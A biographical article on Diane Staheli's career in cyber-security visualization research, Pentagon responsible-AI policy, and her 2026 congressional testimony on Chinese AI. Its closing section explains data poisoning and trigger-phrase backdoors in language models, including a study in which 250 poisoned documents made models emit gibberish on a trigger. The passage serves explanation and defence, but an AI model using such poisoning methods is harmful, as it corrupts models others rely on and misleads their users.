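# Diane Staheli: career from MIT Lincoln Laboratory to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and after

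## Education and research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to 2022

Diane Staheli is a specialist in software and human factors who has worked on computer security and artificial intelligence for the US government. She joined MIT Lincoln Laboratory in 2010 and became Chief of Responsible AI at the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022. She later worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and had returned to Lincoln Laboratory by April 2026.

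MIT runs the laboratory, a federally funded research centre that develops technology for US national security. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they use technology, and the application of that knowledge to design. AI assurance means testing and other work meant to justify confidence that an AI system performs as intended. Responsible AI is the Defense Department's name for putting its ethical principles for AI into practice. The department adopted five principles in February 2020, under which its AI is to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

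### Education, industry and the laboratory

Staheli's first degree was in communication, studio art and film, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. She also holds two master's degrees, one in human factors in information design from Bentley University and one in information technology and software engineering from Harvard University, according to the author note in *Cloudbreak*, a 2016 article by Staheli, Mancuso and colleagues in the laboratory's journal. Before 2010 she worked in industry for ten years, including at a small home-networking startup and a global information security company.

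In 2016 Staheli was a member of the technical staff in the laboratory's Cyber Systems and Operations Group. Jeffrey Gottschalk led the group at one time, and his biography at AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, describes research supporting network defence, attack and exploitation. Staheli did field research with security analysts and designed visual displays based on their needs. She also sat on the board of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's New England chapter and on the programme committee of VizSec, the annual research meeting on visualization for cyber security.

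Staheli led one or more research groups at the Laboratory, but her biographies differ on how many there were and what they worked on. In CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022), an interview, she describes several groups that served cyber security, intelligence, joint operations and homeland security, and says the last group had a strong focus on robustness, resilience, explainability and ethics. *Diane Staheli* (2023), a conference-style biography from the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation (USGIF), mentions one group, which worked on AI assurance and advanced AI research. Constellation Research's later *Diane Staheli* mentions multiple groups and lists AI, sensors and analytics, and cybersecurity operations. These accounts can all be true if the single group is the last one she led before she moved to the Pentagon. None of them gives a group's formal name or the dates she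 led it. The 2016 author note suggests that she became a group leader later, since it lists her as technical staff and a co-author as an assistant group leader.

### Testing security displays

Security analysts watch computer networks for signs of attack, and their monitoring software can raise millions of alerts a day. Since VizSec began in 2004, researchers there had proposed many ways to visualize such data, but it was unclear whether the visualizations helped anyone. Staheli's papers from 2014 to 2016 deal with this problem.

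*Visualization Evaluation for Cyber Security* (2014) examined 130 papers from the meeting's first ten years to see how researchers had tested what they built, and found some form of evaluation in 49 of them. Staheli wrote it with Tamara Yu, R. Jordan Crouser, Suresh Damodaran, Kevin Nam and David O'Gwynn of the laboratory, Sean McKenna of the University of Utah, and Lane Harrison of Tufts University.

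The group sorted these evaluations by what the researchers had measured, such as the usefulness of a tool's features or the mental effort it demanded, and by the part of the system under study, whether the display, the computation behind it or the analyst's workflow. They also recorded the technique, such as interviews, surveys or usability tests, and the kind of user who took part. The most common measure was the usefulness of features, with 27 papers. Only three papers looked at mental workload and two at the effect on collaboration, which is surprising because the field's stated worry was that analysts had more data than they could handle.

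Staheli and colleagues reported that 46% of the evaluations in the survey involved no users, 32% involved experts and 10% involved non-experts, while the remaining 12% omitted the details. These percentages are shares of the evaluations, not of the 130 papers, most of which contained no evaluation. If 81 papers had none, then more than three in five papers reported no test with users, so user testing was rarer than the 46% suggests.

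The percentages in the text also do not match a table in the same paper, which counts 45 papers without users, 21 with experts, 17 with lay users and nine that did not report whether users took part. These add up to 92, nearly twice the 49 papers that supposedly contained an evaluation. The table may include papers that only demonstrated a tool, but the survey does not explain the discrepancy. The percentages are best treated as approximate, but even the table's figures show a shortage of user testing, since users could have taken part in at most 47 papers.

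Many of the "case studies" in VizSec papers were also weaker than the term implies. Under the definition that Staheli and her co-authors used, a formal case study needs real data and real users. A study that lacks either is a usage scenario, which shows how somebody might work with the tool. Of 44 papers since 2006 with either kind of study, only six had a formal case study. The survey found no longitudinal studies, which follow users from their first training until they are proficient, so it provided little evidence of whether a tool would remain in daily use.

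The survey gives sensible reasons for this. Organizations control access to the rooms where analysts work and often forbid recordings, and managers have trouble justifying time spent with researchers when there is little evidence of a benefit. Staheli and her co-authors recommended a common vocabulary for reporting evaluations, wider use of software logs and physiological measures, and placing researchers alongside working analysts. They conceded that many papers described their methods in too little detail to classify easily, which also limits the reliability of the survey's own counts.

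### Designing with little access to users

If a designer has misunderstood the analyst's job, testing the finished tool will reveal it only after the money is spent. A year after the survey, Staheli turned to the earlier stages of design with McKenna and Miriah Meyer, also of Utah. In *Unlocking User-Centered Design Methods for Building Cyber Security Visualizations* (2015), they counted 51 VizSec papers from the previous five years. Roughly 40% included evaluation with users, but only seven discussed repeated evaluation to improve a design, and just one described gathering users' needs and ideas before building anything.

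The paper describes three methods, which the authors had tried in two projects. In the first project, the redesign of a security firm's large software tool, they used qualitative coding. Four members of the design team tagged passages by theme in three published studies of how analysts think and work, and met until they agreed on the tags. This gave them a list of needs in under two months, with hardly any access to analysts. The second project was a web dashboard for a network operations centre, where staff monitor an organization's network. For this the team used personas (profiles of typical users) and data sketches (quick trial charts made with existing software).

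Personas are the clearest example of such a method. The team began with a vague brief for a dashboard to help people communicate about cyber security, which didn't specify who those people were. Over six weeks the designers held a dozen interviews with analysts, managers, researchers working inside cyber operations and others with a business interest in security. From these and earlier research they drew up four profiles: an analyst, a manager of an operations centre, a director of information technology and a chief executive. Each profile described the person's goal, their knowledge of operations and of cyber security, the time span of the data they needed, and questions they would ask, such as whether an attack mattered. The team then drew the relations between the four, with information passing up the organization and decisions passing down.

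The designers used the profiles to narrow the dashboard's audience. A display for chief executives would have been too general, and analysts already had plenty of tools, so the team chose to serve analysts and their managers together. The dashboard therefore had to let analysts explore the data quickly and give managers standard charts they could grasp without training. The team returned to the two profiles whenever it had a design question to settle, until the dashboard was deployed. The whole exercise, including interviews, took less than three months.

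McKenna and colleagues judged each method by whether it produced what the designers wanted at that stage and whether the project ended with a tool in users' hands. This is weak evidence that the methods work, because a project can succeed for many reasons, and nobody built the same dashboard without personas for comparison. Defense Department analysts found the new version of the security firm's tool more usable and effective than the old one, but the paper gives no figures, and the test compared versions of the software rather than ways of designing it. The projects do show that the methods are feasible when analysts have little time to spare.

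The dashboard became BubbleNet, which McKenna, Staheli, C. Fulcher of the laboratory and Meyer described in *BubbleNet* (2016). An early version used a treemap, a chart that packs data into nested shapes by size. The team had shown twenty data sketches to a network analyst at the University of Utah, who found treemaps confusing and liked maps. One analyst's opinion is weak evidence for a design decision, but a later round of testing with other users supported the decision.

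BubbleNet displays each country as a circle on a simplified world map. The circle's size shows the number of network records from that country, and its colour shows how far that number is above average (red) or below it (blue). Next to the map, a bar chart gives daily totals and a grid of coloured squares breaks each day into hours. Other bars group the records by attributes such as priority, and a table lists the details. When an analyst points at any of these, all the others change to match. Selecting a country, for example, shows the hours when its traffic peaks, which are hard to spot in a long list of text alerts.

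Five analysts and four managers tested a prototype on real data from an organization's network. Each spent an hour performing set tasks and thinking aloud while one of the paper's authors moderated and another took notes. They then filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire of ten statements on which an average product scores 68 out of 100. The prototype's mean score was 74.7. One participant gave it 42.5; without that person the mean would have been almost 79. The team also fixed faults between sessions, so the participants did not all test exactly the same version.

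A usability score measures how people feel about using a tool, not whether they catch more attacks with it. BubbleNet scored lower on the statement about wanting to use the system frequently, which McKenna and colleagues took as a possible sign of limited usefulness. They then installed the finished dashboard in a research operations centre and demonstrated it at three working centres, where analysts asked for a tool that could handle many data sources at once. The team rebuilt the dashboard around a map with movable panels.

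That successor closely resembles the Cyber Dashboard described in an article on Cloudbreak that Staheli wrote with Vincent Mancuso, Matthew Leahy and Martine Kalke. Cloudbreak was a four-year Lincoln Laboratory programme that supplied security software to the US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each part of the world. Ordinary defence procurement took at least two or three years to deliver a new system. Cloudbreak engineers instead visited the commands, usually for a week or more at a time, identified needs that several commands shared, and assembled tools from existing software where they could.

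For example, the engineers watched an operator use another Cloudbreak tool, the Cyber Analytical Station, which ranks alerts by how unusual they are. The operator highlighted dozens of table rows and pasted them into a spreadsheet by hand. Nobody had listed this as a requirement, but within three days the team wrote a function to do it, tested it and delivered it to several commands. The Cyber Dashboard went through 92 versions in 2015 alone.

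Staheli and colleagues learned that operators ignored features that took many steps and expected military software to behave like Google, on browsers too old to run the latest web technology. Most operators moved to another post within two or three years, so a design could not depend on their experience. The article also credits the Cyber Analytical Station with improving operators' efficiency and accuracy, but it reports no measurements, and Staheli and colleagues had built the tool themselves. By the standard of the 2014 survey, Cloudbreak had the prolonged contact with real users that VizSec research lacked, but it still had no published test of performance over time.

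### Human-machine teaming and the JAIC study

So far the software had mostly sorted and displayed data, while a person did the reasoning. In a 2019 paper with Steven Gomez and Mancuso, Staheli examined how the two might share more of the work through human-machine teaming, which means dividing a task between people and software agents so that each supports the other. Gomez, also on the laboratory's staff, had written a doctoral dissertation at Brown University on better ways to evaluate visualization systems, and worked on explainable AI as well as security.

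Gomez, Mancuso and Staheli (2019), in *Considerations for Human-Machine Teaming in Cybersecurity*, divide an analyst's work into three stages. In the first, the analyst organizes data feeds by filtering and cleaning them. In the second, which they call toolsmithing and analytic interaction, the analyst uses visualizations and other tools to interpret the output of algorithms. In the third, assessment, people combine the information into a conclusion and communicate it to others. An analyst may repeat these stages. For example, someone assessing a threat might discover that the attacker has an unexpected capability and go back to look for signs of it.

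The earlier tools roughly show what software can contribute at each stage. The Cyber Analytical Station saved analysts work at the first stage by attaching a location and an organization to each raw network address as the data came in. Its ranking of unusual events helped with the second stage, as did BubbleNet's linked charts. The tools offered much less for assessment. The Cyber Dashboard let analysts save a display and send colleagues a link to it, but they still had to judge for themselves what an attack meant.

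Gomez and colleagues argue for integrating computer agents more closely with human operators at all three stages, and they end with a list of research goals. They base their case on how difficult the job is, since network activity changes fast, some of it comes from adversaries who may be trying to deceive, and a mistake can let an attack pass unnoticed. These conditions are also a reason for caution, because an adversary can try to mislead the software too, and an analyst who has delegated the filtering may never see what the software discarded. The paper is a discussion and a research agenda, so it cannot settle how much to delegate.

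These papers come no closer than this to Staheli's later field. They are studies of how people use analytical tools, and machine learning appears in them mainly as one source of alerts. The evidence for her work on AI assurance before 2022 comes from her biographies and her own description of the last group she led. In the CDAO interview she called the move to the Pentagon "a natural evolution" of her earlier work. That is fair on the human side of the subject, since she had been asking since 2014 whether tools work for the people who must rely on them.

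Staheli had also worked with the Pentagon's AI staff before she joined them. The Defense Department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 and merged it into the CDAO in 2022. In the same interview, Staheli said that she worked with the centre's leaders at its inception on a study that helped define its first missions. USGIF also lists the JAIC among the organizations that her programmes supported. Neither account describes the study's method or recommendations, so it is unclear how far the study shaped the centre's choices.

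## Chief of Responsible AI at the Pentagon, from 2022

The CDAO was only a few months old when Staheli joined. Until 2022, four Pentagon bodies shared the department's work on data and AI: the JAIC, a team of technologists known as the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's staff, and the programme behind Advana, a data platform under the department's comptroller. The department merged them into the CDAO, DefenseScoop later reported. The new office started work in February 2022, and in April the department named Craig Martell, a commercial technology executive, as the office's first chief.

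Alka Patel became the JAIC's responsible AI lead in early 2020, around the time the department adopted its five principles. Patel left in October 2021 after 20 months, several weeks before the department announced the merger.

### Appointment and duties

The CDAO announced Staheli's appointment on 1 June 2022, according to its *News / Media* list. On the same day, the office declared itself fully operational and introduced Joe Larson as its deputy chief for algorithmic warfare. Nextgov's *With New Hires, Pentagon’s AI Office Reaches Full Operating Capability* (2022) reported that Larson came from Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in military imagery. Staheli had probably started in May, since the CDAO's December 2022 interview with her indicates that she arrived some weeks before the announcement.

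Staheli led the Responsible AI Division. FedScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence* reported that she would help steer the department's policies, practices, standards and metrics for buying and building trustworthy AI. A CDAO spokeswoman cited her experience in military research and her part in an AI assurance working group at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The government technology news site MeriTalk (2022) added that she had previously managed web projects and infrastructure at the security company RSA.

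### The Pathway

Staheli's main tool was the Pathway, which the department published three weeks after announcing her appointment. It grew out of a May 2021 memorandum in which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, reaffirmed the five principles and set six priorities, which she called tenets, for applying them. The tenets cover governance, the trust of troops who use AI, developing and buying products, checking requirements, the wider "ecosystem" of tools and outside partners, and the workforce.

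The Pathway is 47 pages long and sets goals, tasks and estimated timelines for each tenet, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). The department calls the tasks lines of effort. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 64 of them in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*.

Each line of effort belongs to a named office or group of offices. The CDAO has the central role of writing guidance and policy, and the department's components, such as the military services and defence agencies, carry out most of the work. One of their first tasks was to appoint or hire a responsible AI lead. Those leads then had a year to send the CDAO their best examples of AI use, the ways systems had failed, and the steps taken to reduce the risks. The components also had to find their own staff and money for this work,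 which left much of the outcome outside the control of Staheli's division.

The AI inventory, line of effort 1.2.4, helped put into practice the principle called "responsible", which requires the department's personnel to exercise judgment and care and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use. Under the governance tenet, this means continuous oversight of AI across the department, so the department needed a list of its AI systems. Staheli's division began collecting the data with GameChanger, an existing Advana application that used AI to help staff work through policy documents.

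### Who wrote it

The cover of the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) credits the department's Responsible AI Working Council, which prepared it under Hicks's memorandum. The council therefore had about a year for the work, and Staheli was there for the last few weeks. Labels inside the published file show that somebody revised the cover on 3 June and that the version Hicks signed dates from 15 June. In the introduction to the December interview, the CDAO's public affairs staff wrote that Staheli "spearheaded this important document to publication", which is true only of the last stage.

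The Pathway's cover lists no individual drafters. Patel was still the JAIC's lead in the first months after the memorandum and may have contributed, but her role is not documented. The six tenets were Hicks's, and the council had most likely settled the main lines of effort before Staheli arrived. Staheli can fairly take credit for helping to get a nearly finished document signed and released, and for planning what came next. Her later Constellation Research biography says she launched the Pathway, which is more accurate than "spearheaded".

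Staheli spoke more modestly in the interview, saying that the working council had been "instrumental in shaping our current direction" and that the CDAO's part was to synchronize and coordinate other people's efforts. When the Pathway came out, FedScoop had similarly reported that she would steer its implementation and give day-to-day expertise to those doing the work.

### The programme of December 2022

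Six months into the job, Staheli said her first priority was to provide technical tools for developers and other tools for responsible AI specialists, programme managers and senior leaders. Her team planned to begin by separating existing tools that serve responsible AI in particular, for example by reducing bias or explaining a model's output, from those that are part of running any machine learning system well. The team would then try out promising candidates in pilot programmes. Staheli expected a "minimally viable product" of the whole suite within a year.

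The division met this deadline, issuing the Responsible AI Toolkit inside the department in September 2023 and to the public that November. After Staheli left, the CDAO published frameworks for testing and evaluating AI in May 2024. In December 2024 it published a version of the toolkit for generative AI, which it described as sharing the original's structure and much of its content.

CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases, or specific situations in which somebody employs AI, as of February 2026. The department can evidently count its AI projects now, but the figure may not come from the inventory that Staheli described, and it doesn't show how well anyone oversees the projects.

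Staheli wanted a responsible AI curriculum for the whole department, with a baseline for each kind of job and deeper courses for those who might make a career of it. She also said that the CDAO was starting an academic consortium to encourage basic research and introduce students to defence problems. CDAO's *Blog*, which lists the office's posts from 2021 to August 2025, has no entry announcing either one. The office could have run courses without posting about them, and it does say that it creates training for the components. But in October 2026 GAO was still recommending that the office address its responsible AI workforce needs.

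Staheli described the Working Council as already a success. She said the department had formalized it after adopting the Pathway, and she expected it to identify "bright spots" and "pain points" and to shape future policy. In its report, GAO recommends that the CDAO define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum where the components discuss and resolve responsible AI issues. If this forum is the council or its successor, it still lacked some basic rules four years after Staheli called it formalized.

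Finally, Staheli wanted to measure how many Pathway tasks the department had completed and whether the work was "having an impact". This was the most important of her plans, because an office can finish every task on a list without making any system safer. She promised a report to the responsible AI community in 2023. The CDAO's blog list contains no such report, and none of the office's announcements of the toolkit gives figures on its effects.

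### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The toolkit is a website that guides a project team through questions, assessments and tools over the life of an AI system. The CDAO based it on existing AI ethics frameworks and made its use voluntary, as CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) explains. MeriTalk reported that Margie Palmieri, then the office's deputy chief, reduced the toolkit to three questions: whether the AI does what it should, whether it avoids doing what it should not, and whether its users are trained to use it properly.

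At the centre is an assessment called SHIELD, which has six steps in sequence, as the law firm Akin Gump set out in Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). The letters stand for the steps:

- Set foundations: the team identifies the ethical, legal and policy requirements that apply, and writes down its concerns about the project.
- Hone operationalizations: it turns these into things it can check.
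- Improve and innovate: it uses tools to reduce the problems it has found.
- Evaluate status: it judges how far it has met the requirements.
- Log for traceability: it records what it did and why.
- Detect: it keeps monitoring the system for faults once people are using it.

Suppose a team is building software to recognize vehicles in drone footage. In the first step, the team might note that the software might fail in snow. In the second, it would choose a measure, such as the error rate on winter images, and set an acceptable level. If the software did badly, the team might add winter images to the training data, test again and record the result. The team would then watch for the same fault in the field, where conditions can differ from those in any test set.

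This turns a vague principle such as "reliable" into something a team can test, and leaves a record that others can inspect. But the toolkit is voluntary. Teams that are already careful are the most likely to use it, and a team in a hurry can skip it. Even a team that follows every step may set its acceptable error rate too high.

The CDAO considered the first release incomplete. Its staff planned to add project management tools, standard contract language for buying AI, and a guidebook on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Staheli had said in the interview that her division was already working on the acquisition tasks with Tradewind, a group that helps the department buy AI.

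Akin Gump credits the toolkit to the Responsible AI Division, the Working Council and experts from universities, industry and government. Its chief architect was Matthew Johnson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist with a doctorate from Cambridge who had consulted for Google AI. Staheli set the goal and deadline and led the division during at least part of the work. Constellation Research lists the toolkit's launch among her accomplishments. The CDAO's announcement on 14 November 2023 does not mention her or Johnson.

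It is therefore uncertain whether she was still chief on the day of the release. The latest dated evidence of her in the post is her USGIF biography, updated on 14 March 2023. By 20 February 2024 Johnson was acting chief, the title he used in a briefing with Michael Hanna, a naval intelligence officer. Staheli left during those eleven months, and her next job was at OSTP. The toolkit's internal and public releases both fall in the same period. She may have launched it herself, or the biography may be crediting her with a project she had nearly finished.

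### NATO's review board

As chief, Staheli was also the first US representative on NATO's Data and AI Review Board, according to Constellation Research. In 2021, NATO had adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, which overlap heavily with the Pentagon's five. Both sets include reliability, governability and traceability, and NATO's adds lawfulness. NATO (2022) describes the board as a forum for the allies and the focal point of its efforts to put the principles into practice. The work resembled Staheli's job in Washington, but she had to agree on the details with other governments.

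The board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on a certification standard for AI and data projects. The standard was meant to give companies and institutions concrete checks to show that a project met international law and NATO's values, and NATO (2023) expected to finish it by the end of that year. Staheli was Chief of Responsible AI at the time, so she was probably the US representative when the work began, but her contribution to the standard is not on record. Johnson later took over the US seat and became co-chair of the board's group on assessments, toolkits and standards (CDAO, *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, 2025).

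### The argument over speed

Since Staheli left, the main dispute over responsible AI at the Pentagon has been whether it slows the military down. The Pathway argued that it speeds adoption, because commanders hesitate to use systems they don't trust and should adopt a system sooner if they have evidence that it works. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, made the same case to a military audience, arguing that responsible AI gives troops and commanders assurance and so preserves their tactical advantage.

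Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, took a very different view in the AI strategy the Department of War (2026) issued in January 2026. (The Defense Department has used that secondary name since September 2025.) Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He redefined responsible AI under the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", rejecting models with "ideological 'tuning'" and calling for models free of supplier restrictions on lawful military uses. He gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. A new board can waive requirements not set by statute.

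Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats responsible AI and ethical considerations as "blockers" for the department to eliminate. This goes somewhat further than the text. Hegseth's list of blockers includes testing, certification, contracting and data sharing, but the strategy covers responsible AI in a separate passage, mainly about the behaviour of commercial models and the terms on which companies sell them. The strategy neither repeals nor mentions the five principles or the Pathway, but Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it. Testing is also the main source of the evidence that the Pathway relies on to build trust, so waiving it would weaken responsible AI in practice even if every principle remained in force.

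The Pathway's argument is plausible but hard to test. A test would need to show whether systems that went through the toolkit reached the troops sooner, or failed less often, than similar systems that did not. A simple comparison would mislead, because teams choose whether to use the toolkit and more capable teams may be more likely to do so. The impact measures Staheli proposed in 2022 would have been a start. The metrics Hegseth ordered cover speed of deployment, use and effect on missions, which would measure how fast the department adopts AI but not necessarily how often the AI goes wrong.

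### The post, the Pathway and the toolkit by late 2026

The post remained through several reorganizations. Johnson was full chief by July 2025, and a later biography, the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, gives him the same title under the department's new name. It adds AI assurance to his responsibilities and says that his division leads the department's red teaming of the most advanced AI models. The job has therefore moved closer to technical testing, the part of the field nearest to the work of Staheli's last research group at Lincoln Laboratory.

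The CDAO, the office above Responsible AI, lost some standing in August 2025. Its head had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but that month Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, placed the CDAO under the official in charge of research and engineering to speed up the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The CDAO also kept changing leaders. Martell resigned in early 2024, Radha Plumb served until January 2025, and Douglas Matty took over later that year. By January 2026 the chief was Cameron Stanley.

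Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May, in *Written Statement for the Record*, that more than 1.2 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, and that it had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. The statement covers targeting, drones, data and computing centres, but does not mention the Pathway or the toolkit. It is a list of priorities rather than a full account of the office's work, but it suggests what the leadership was focusing on.

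Citing GAO findings, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office responsible for the safeguards had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. Even a full staff of ten would have struggled to advise on 378 use cases, let alone tens of thousands of agents.

Officially the Pathway remained in force. GAO still treated it as the document that assigns responsibility for the work, and in September 2026 CDAO's *Responsible AI* page still offered the Pathway and both toolkits to the public. CDAO says on the same page that the department does not develop or deploy AI "unless they are aligned with DoD's AI Ethical Principles". An NPR report the next month contradicted this. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reported that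 officials acknowledged that the department's AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines. The projects GAO examined included weapons that use AI to recognize targets and to see through camouflage. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

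## White House, NIST and the return to Lincoln Laboratory

Staheli moved from the Pentagon to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Constellation Research gives her title as Assistant Director, AI Applications, and describes the job as leading work on AI risk management and on AI research and development for public missions.

She probably started at OSTP after 2 October 2023. The office's staff list of that date (OSTP 2023) doesn't include her or anyone with her later title. It includes even interns and consultants, so it would be odd for it to omit an assistant director. If she went straight from one job to the other, she was still at the Pentagon for the toolkit's internal release and moved before late February 2024, when Johnson was already acting chief. Her Constellation Research profile lists 24 years in technology. She had spent ten years in industry before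 2010, so the profile probably dates from about 2024.

USCC's *Diane Staheli, MIT Lincoln Laboratory*, a short witness biography from 2026, lists two more posts. She worked at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and was a visiting research fellow at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The biography gives no dates for either post and describes all her White House work only as AI, cybersecurity and emerging technology. Constellation Research's profile mentions neither post, so both may have come later, but a short profile could have left them out, and her two White House jobs could have overlapped.

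By April 2026 Staheli was back at Lincoln Laboratory as a senior member of the technical staff in the Cyber Security and Information Sciences Division. Her title does not show whether she leads a group again.

### The hearing of 30 April 2026

The fullest public statement of Staheli's views since she left the Pentagon is her testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. She had not testified there before. The hearing was about how China acquires and uses data. Staheli spoke about artificial intelligence, and the other three witnesses on her panel covered defence systems, cars and biotechnology.

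She submitted a written statement, *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and read a shorter version aloud. The transcript, USCC's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), also includes her answers to the commissioners, which are sometimes more direct than the statement.

### Open models and factory data

Staheli mainly argues that China's open AI models and its manufacturing strengthen each other. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Chinese open models are cheap to run and adapt, so factories, warehouses and makers of low-cost robots can adopt them more easily.

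A model used in such a place can produce records that exist nowhere on the internet. If a warehouse uses one to direct its robots, for example, sensors and error logs record each attempt to move a box and whether it succeeded. Developers can train the next model on these records, which should make it more reliable in warehouses and lead more warehouses to use it. Staheli gave similar examples of delivery routes that shorten or lengthen delays and automated inspections that catch or miss a defect. Competitors with fewer machines in use would find such data hard to reproduce.

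She took the outline of this argument from the commission's staff. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) had described how wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements and then to further adoption. Luong also reported that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. That is good evidence that programmers use Chinese models, but weak evidence about factories.

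Staheli also argued that factory data will matter more in future. She wrote that many researchers expect the next large gains in language models to come from better awareness of the real world, stronger reasoning over many steps, and "physical intelligence", the ability to act through machines. Her sources here are thin and include policy recommendations from MIT and, for the claim that AI coding already benefits from such data, the website of Poolside, a company that builds coding models.

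The weak point in the loop is getting the data back to the developer. If a factory downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the developer sees none of the sensor readings. A closed model running on the developer's servers would be better for collecting data. Staheli wrote only that industrial deployments "have the potential" to reach these data. She also wrote that the Chinese state could get around the problem because it treats data as a national resource and can push companies, research institutes and defence organizations to pool theirs. American companies mostly treat data as private property, so the United States may hold more data in total and still find them harder to combine.

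Four months later, the commission's staff examined this pooling more closely in *The People's Republic of Data* (USCC, 2026). They reported that the share of data transactions that went through or were registered with China's official exchanges rose from under 5% in 2021 to around 20% in 2024, but that private firms have hesitated to take part and much of the data is of low quality. As of 2023, government agencies and state-owned companies accounted for most of the data sold on the country's first exchange, in Guiyang. These figures cover data of every kind, so they do not show how much factory data reaches AI developers. The staff agreed with Staheli about which data is scarce, writing that AI developers have largely used up the open web and that the advantage now lies in industrial and physical-world data.

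The same brief complicates her claim that Chinese privacy rules are much looser than American or European ones. China's three main data laws, from 2016 and 2021, firmly limit what data private companies may collect, use and transfer, but leave the state broad control. Staheli's claim is more convincing for the uses she listed that involve the state, such as facial recognition and crowd analysis, than for an ordinary Chinese company that wants to train a model on its customers' data.

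### Export controls and distillation

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Staheli judged these controls "reasonably effective" at keeping Chinese models behind the best American ones. But she thought the gap was narrowing because Chinese laboratories had learned to get more out of the chips they have and some Chinese developers had copied American models by distillation.

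In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Staheli was describing distillation of a competitor's closed model, which she counted as a way of taking intellectual property.

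As evidence she cited Anthropic, which makes one of the models in question. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and so has an interest in the matter, but it can also see the traffic to its own service, which outsiders can't. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the same hearing that Alphabet and OpenAI had made similar accusations. Citing common estimates, he put the American lead at around six or seven months, and he described the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of American chips. Staheli left smuggling out of her account. If it happens on that scale, the gap is narrowing partly because of poor enforcement of the controls, as well as Chinese ingenuity.

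She concluded that China could close much of the gap in practical uses of AI while remaining modestly behind on the hardest tests. Later evidence supports most of this. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy, and that companies choose them because they are inexpensive, easy to customize and close to the frontier in performance. It also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

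That last finding goes further than Staheli did and fits poorly with her main argument. Distillation gives a Chinese developer what American models can already do, while factory data would let it do things those models do badly or not at all. If distillation explains most of the progress so far, the factory loop is still largely a forecast, and blocking distillation would hurt Chinese developers more than her testimony suggests. But it would not affect the factories, so her worry about them could still prove more important over a longer period.

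China may also change its open strategy. In November 2026 it proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models, according to the bulletin listed in USCC's *All Announcements*. If the rules covered published weights, foreign companies would find it harder to get the newest Chinese models. Chinese factories could keep using them, so the loop could continue inside the country.

### Data poisoning

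Staheli gave almost as much space to data poisoning, a danger not tied to any particular country. Data poisoning means planting harmful material in data that somebody will use to train a model. Developers gather much of their text from public web pages, which anyone can create.

She described two forms. In the first, an attacker publishes many posts that link an ordinary subject to a false or slanted idea. Her example was classical music, which a poisoned model might describe as boring or outdated. In the second, the attacker plants a rare phrase paired with a particular behaviour. The model acts normally until somebody types the phrase, when it might produce propaganda or reveal sensitive information. Security researchers call this a backdoor. It is hard to find because standard tests do not contain the phrase, so the model can still do well on them.

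When Commissioner Leland Miller asked how the country should defend itself, Staheli said that a sophisticated adversary could poison the shared datasets with "as few as 250 documents". The number comes from a study that Anthropic published in October 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added documents to the training data that contained normal text, then a trigger word, then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish in response to the trigger, but with 100 the attack was unreliable.

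Poisoning the larger models took no more documents than poisoning the small ones. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data. This was surprising because many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

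Staheli had the number right, but the study supports less than her answer implied. The leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents would be enough for one of them. Gibberish is also easy to teach and does little harm. The study did not show that so few documents could make a model spread propaganda or reveal secrets, as in her written example. The researchers also put the documents in the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them collected from the web and past the developer's filters.

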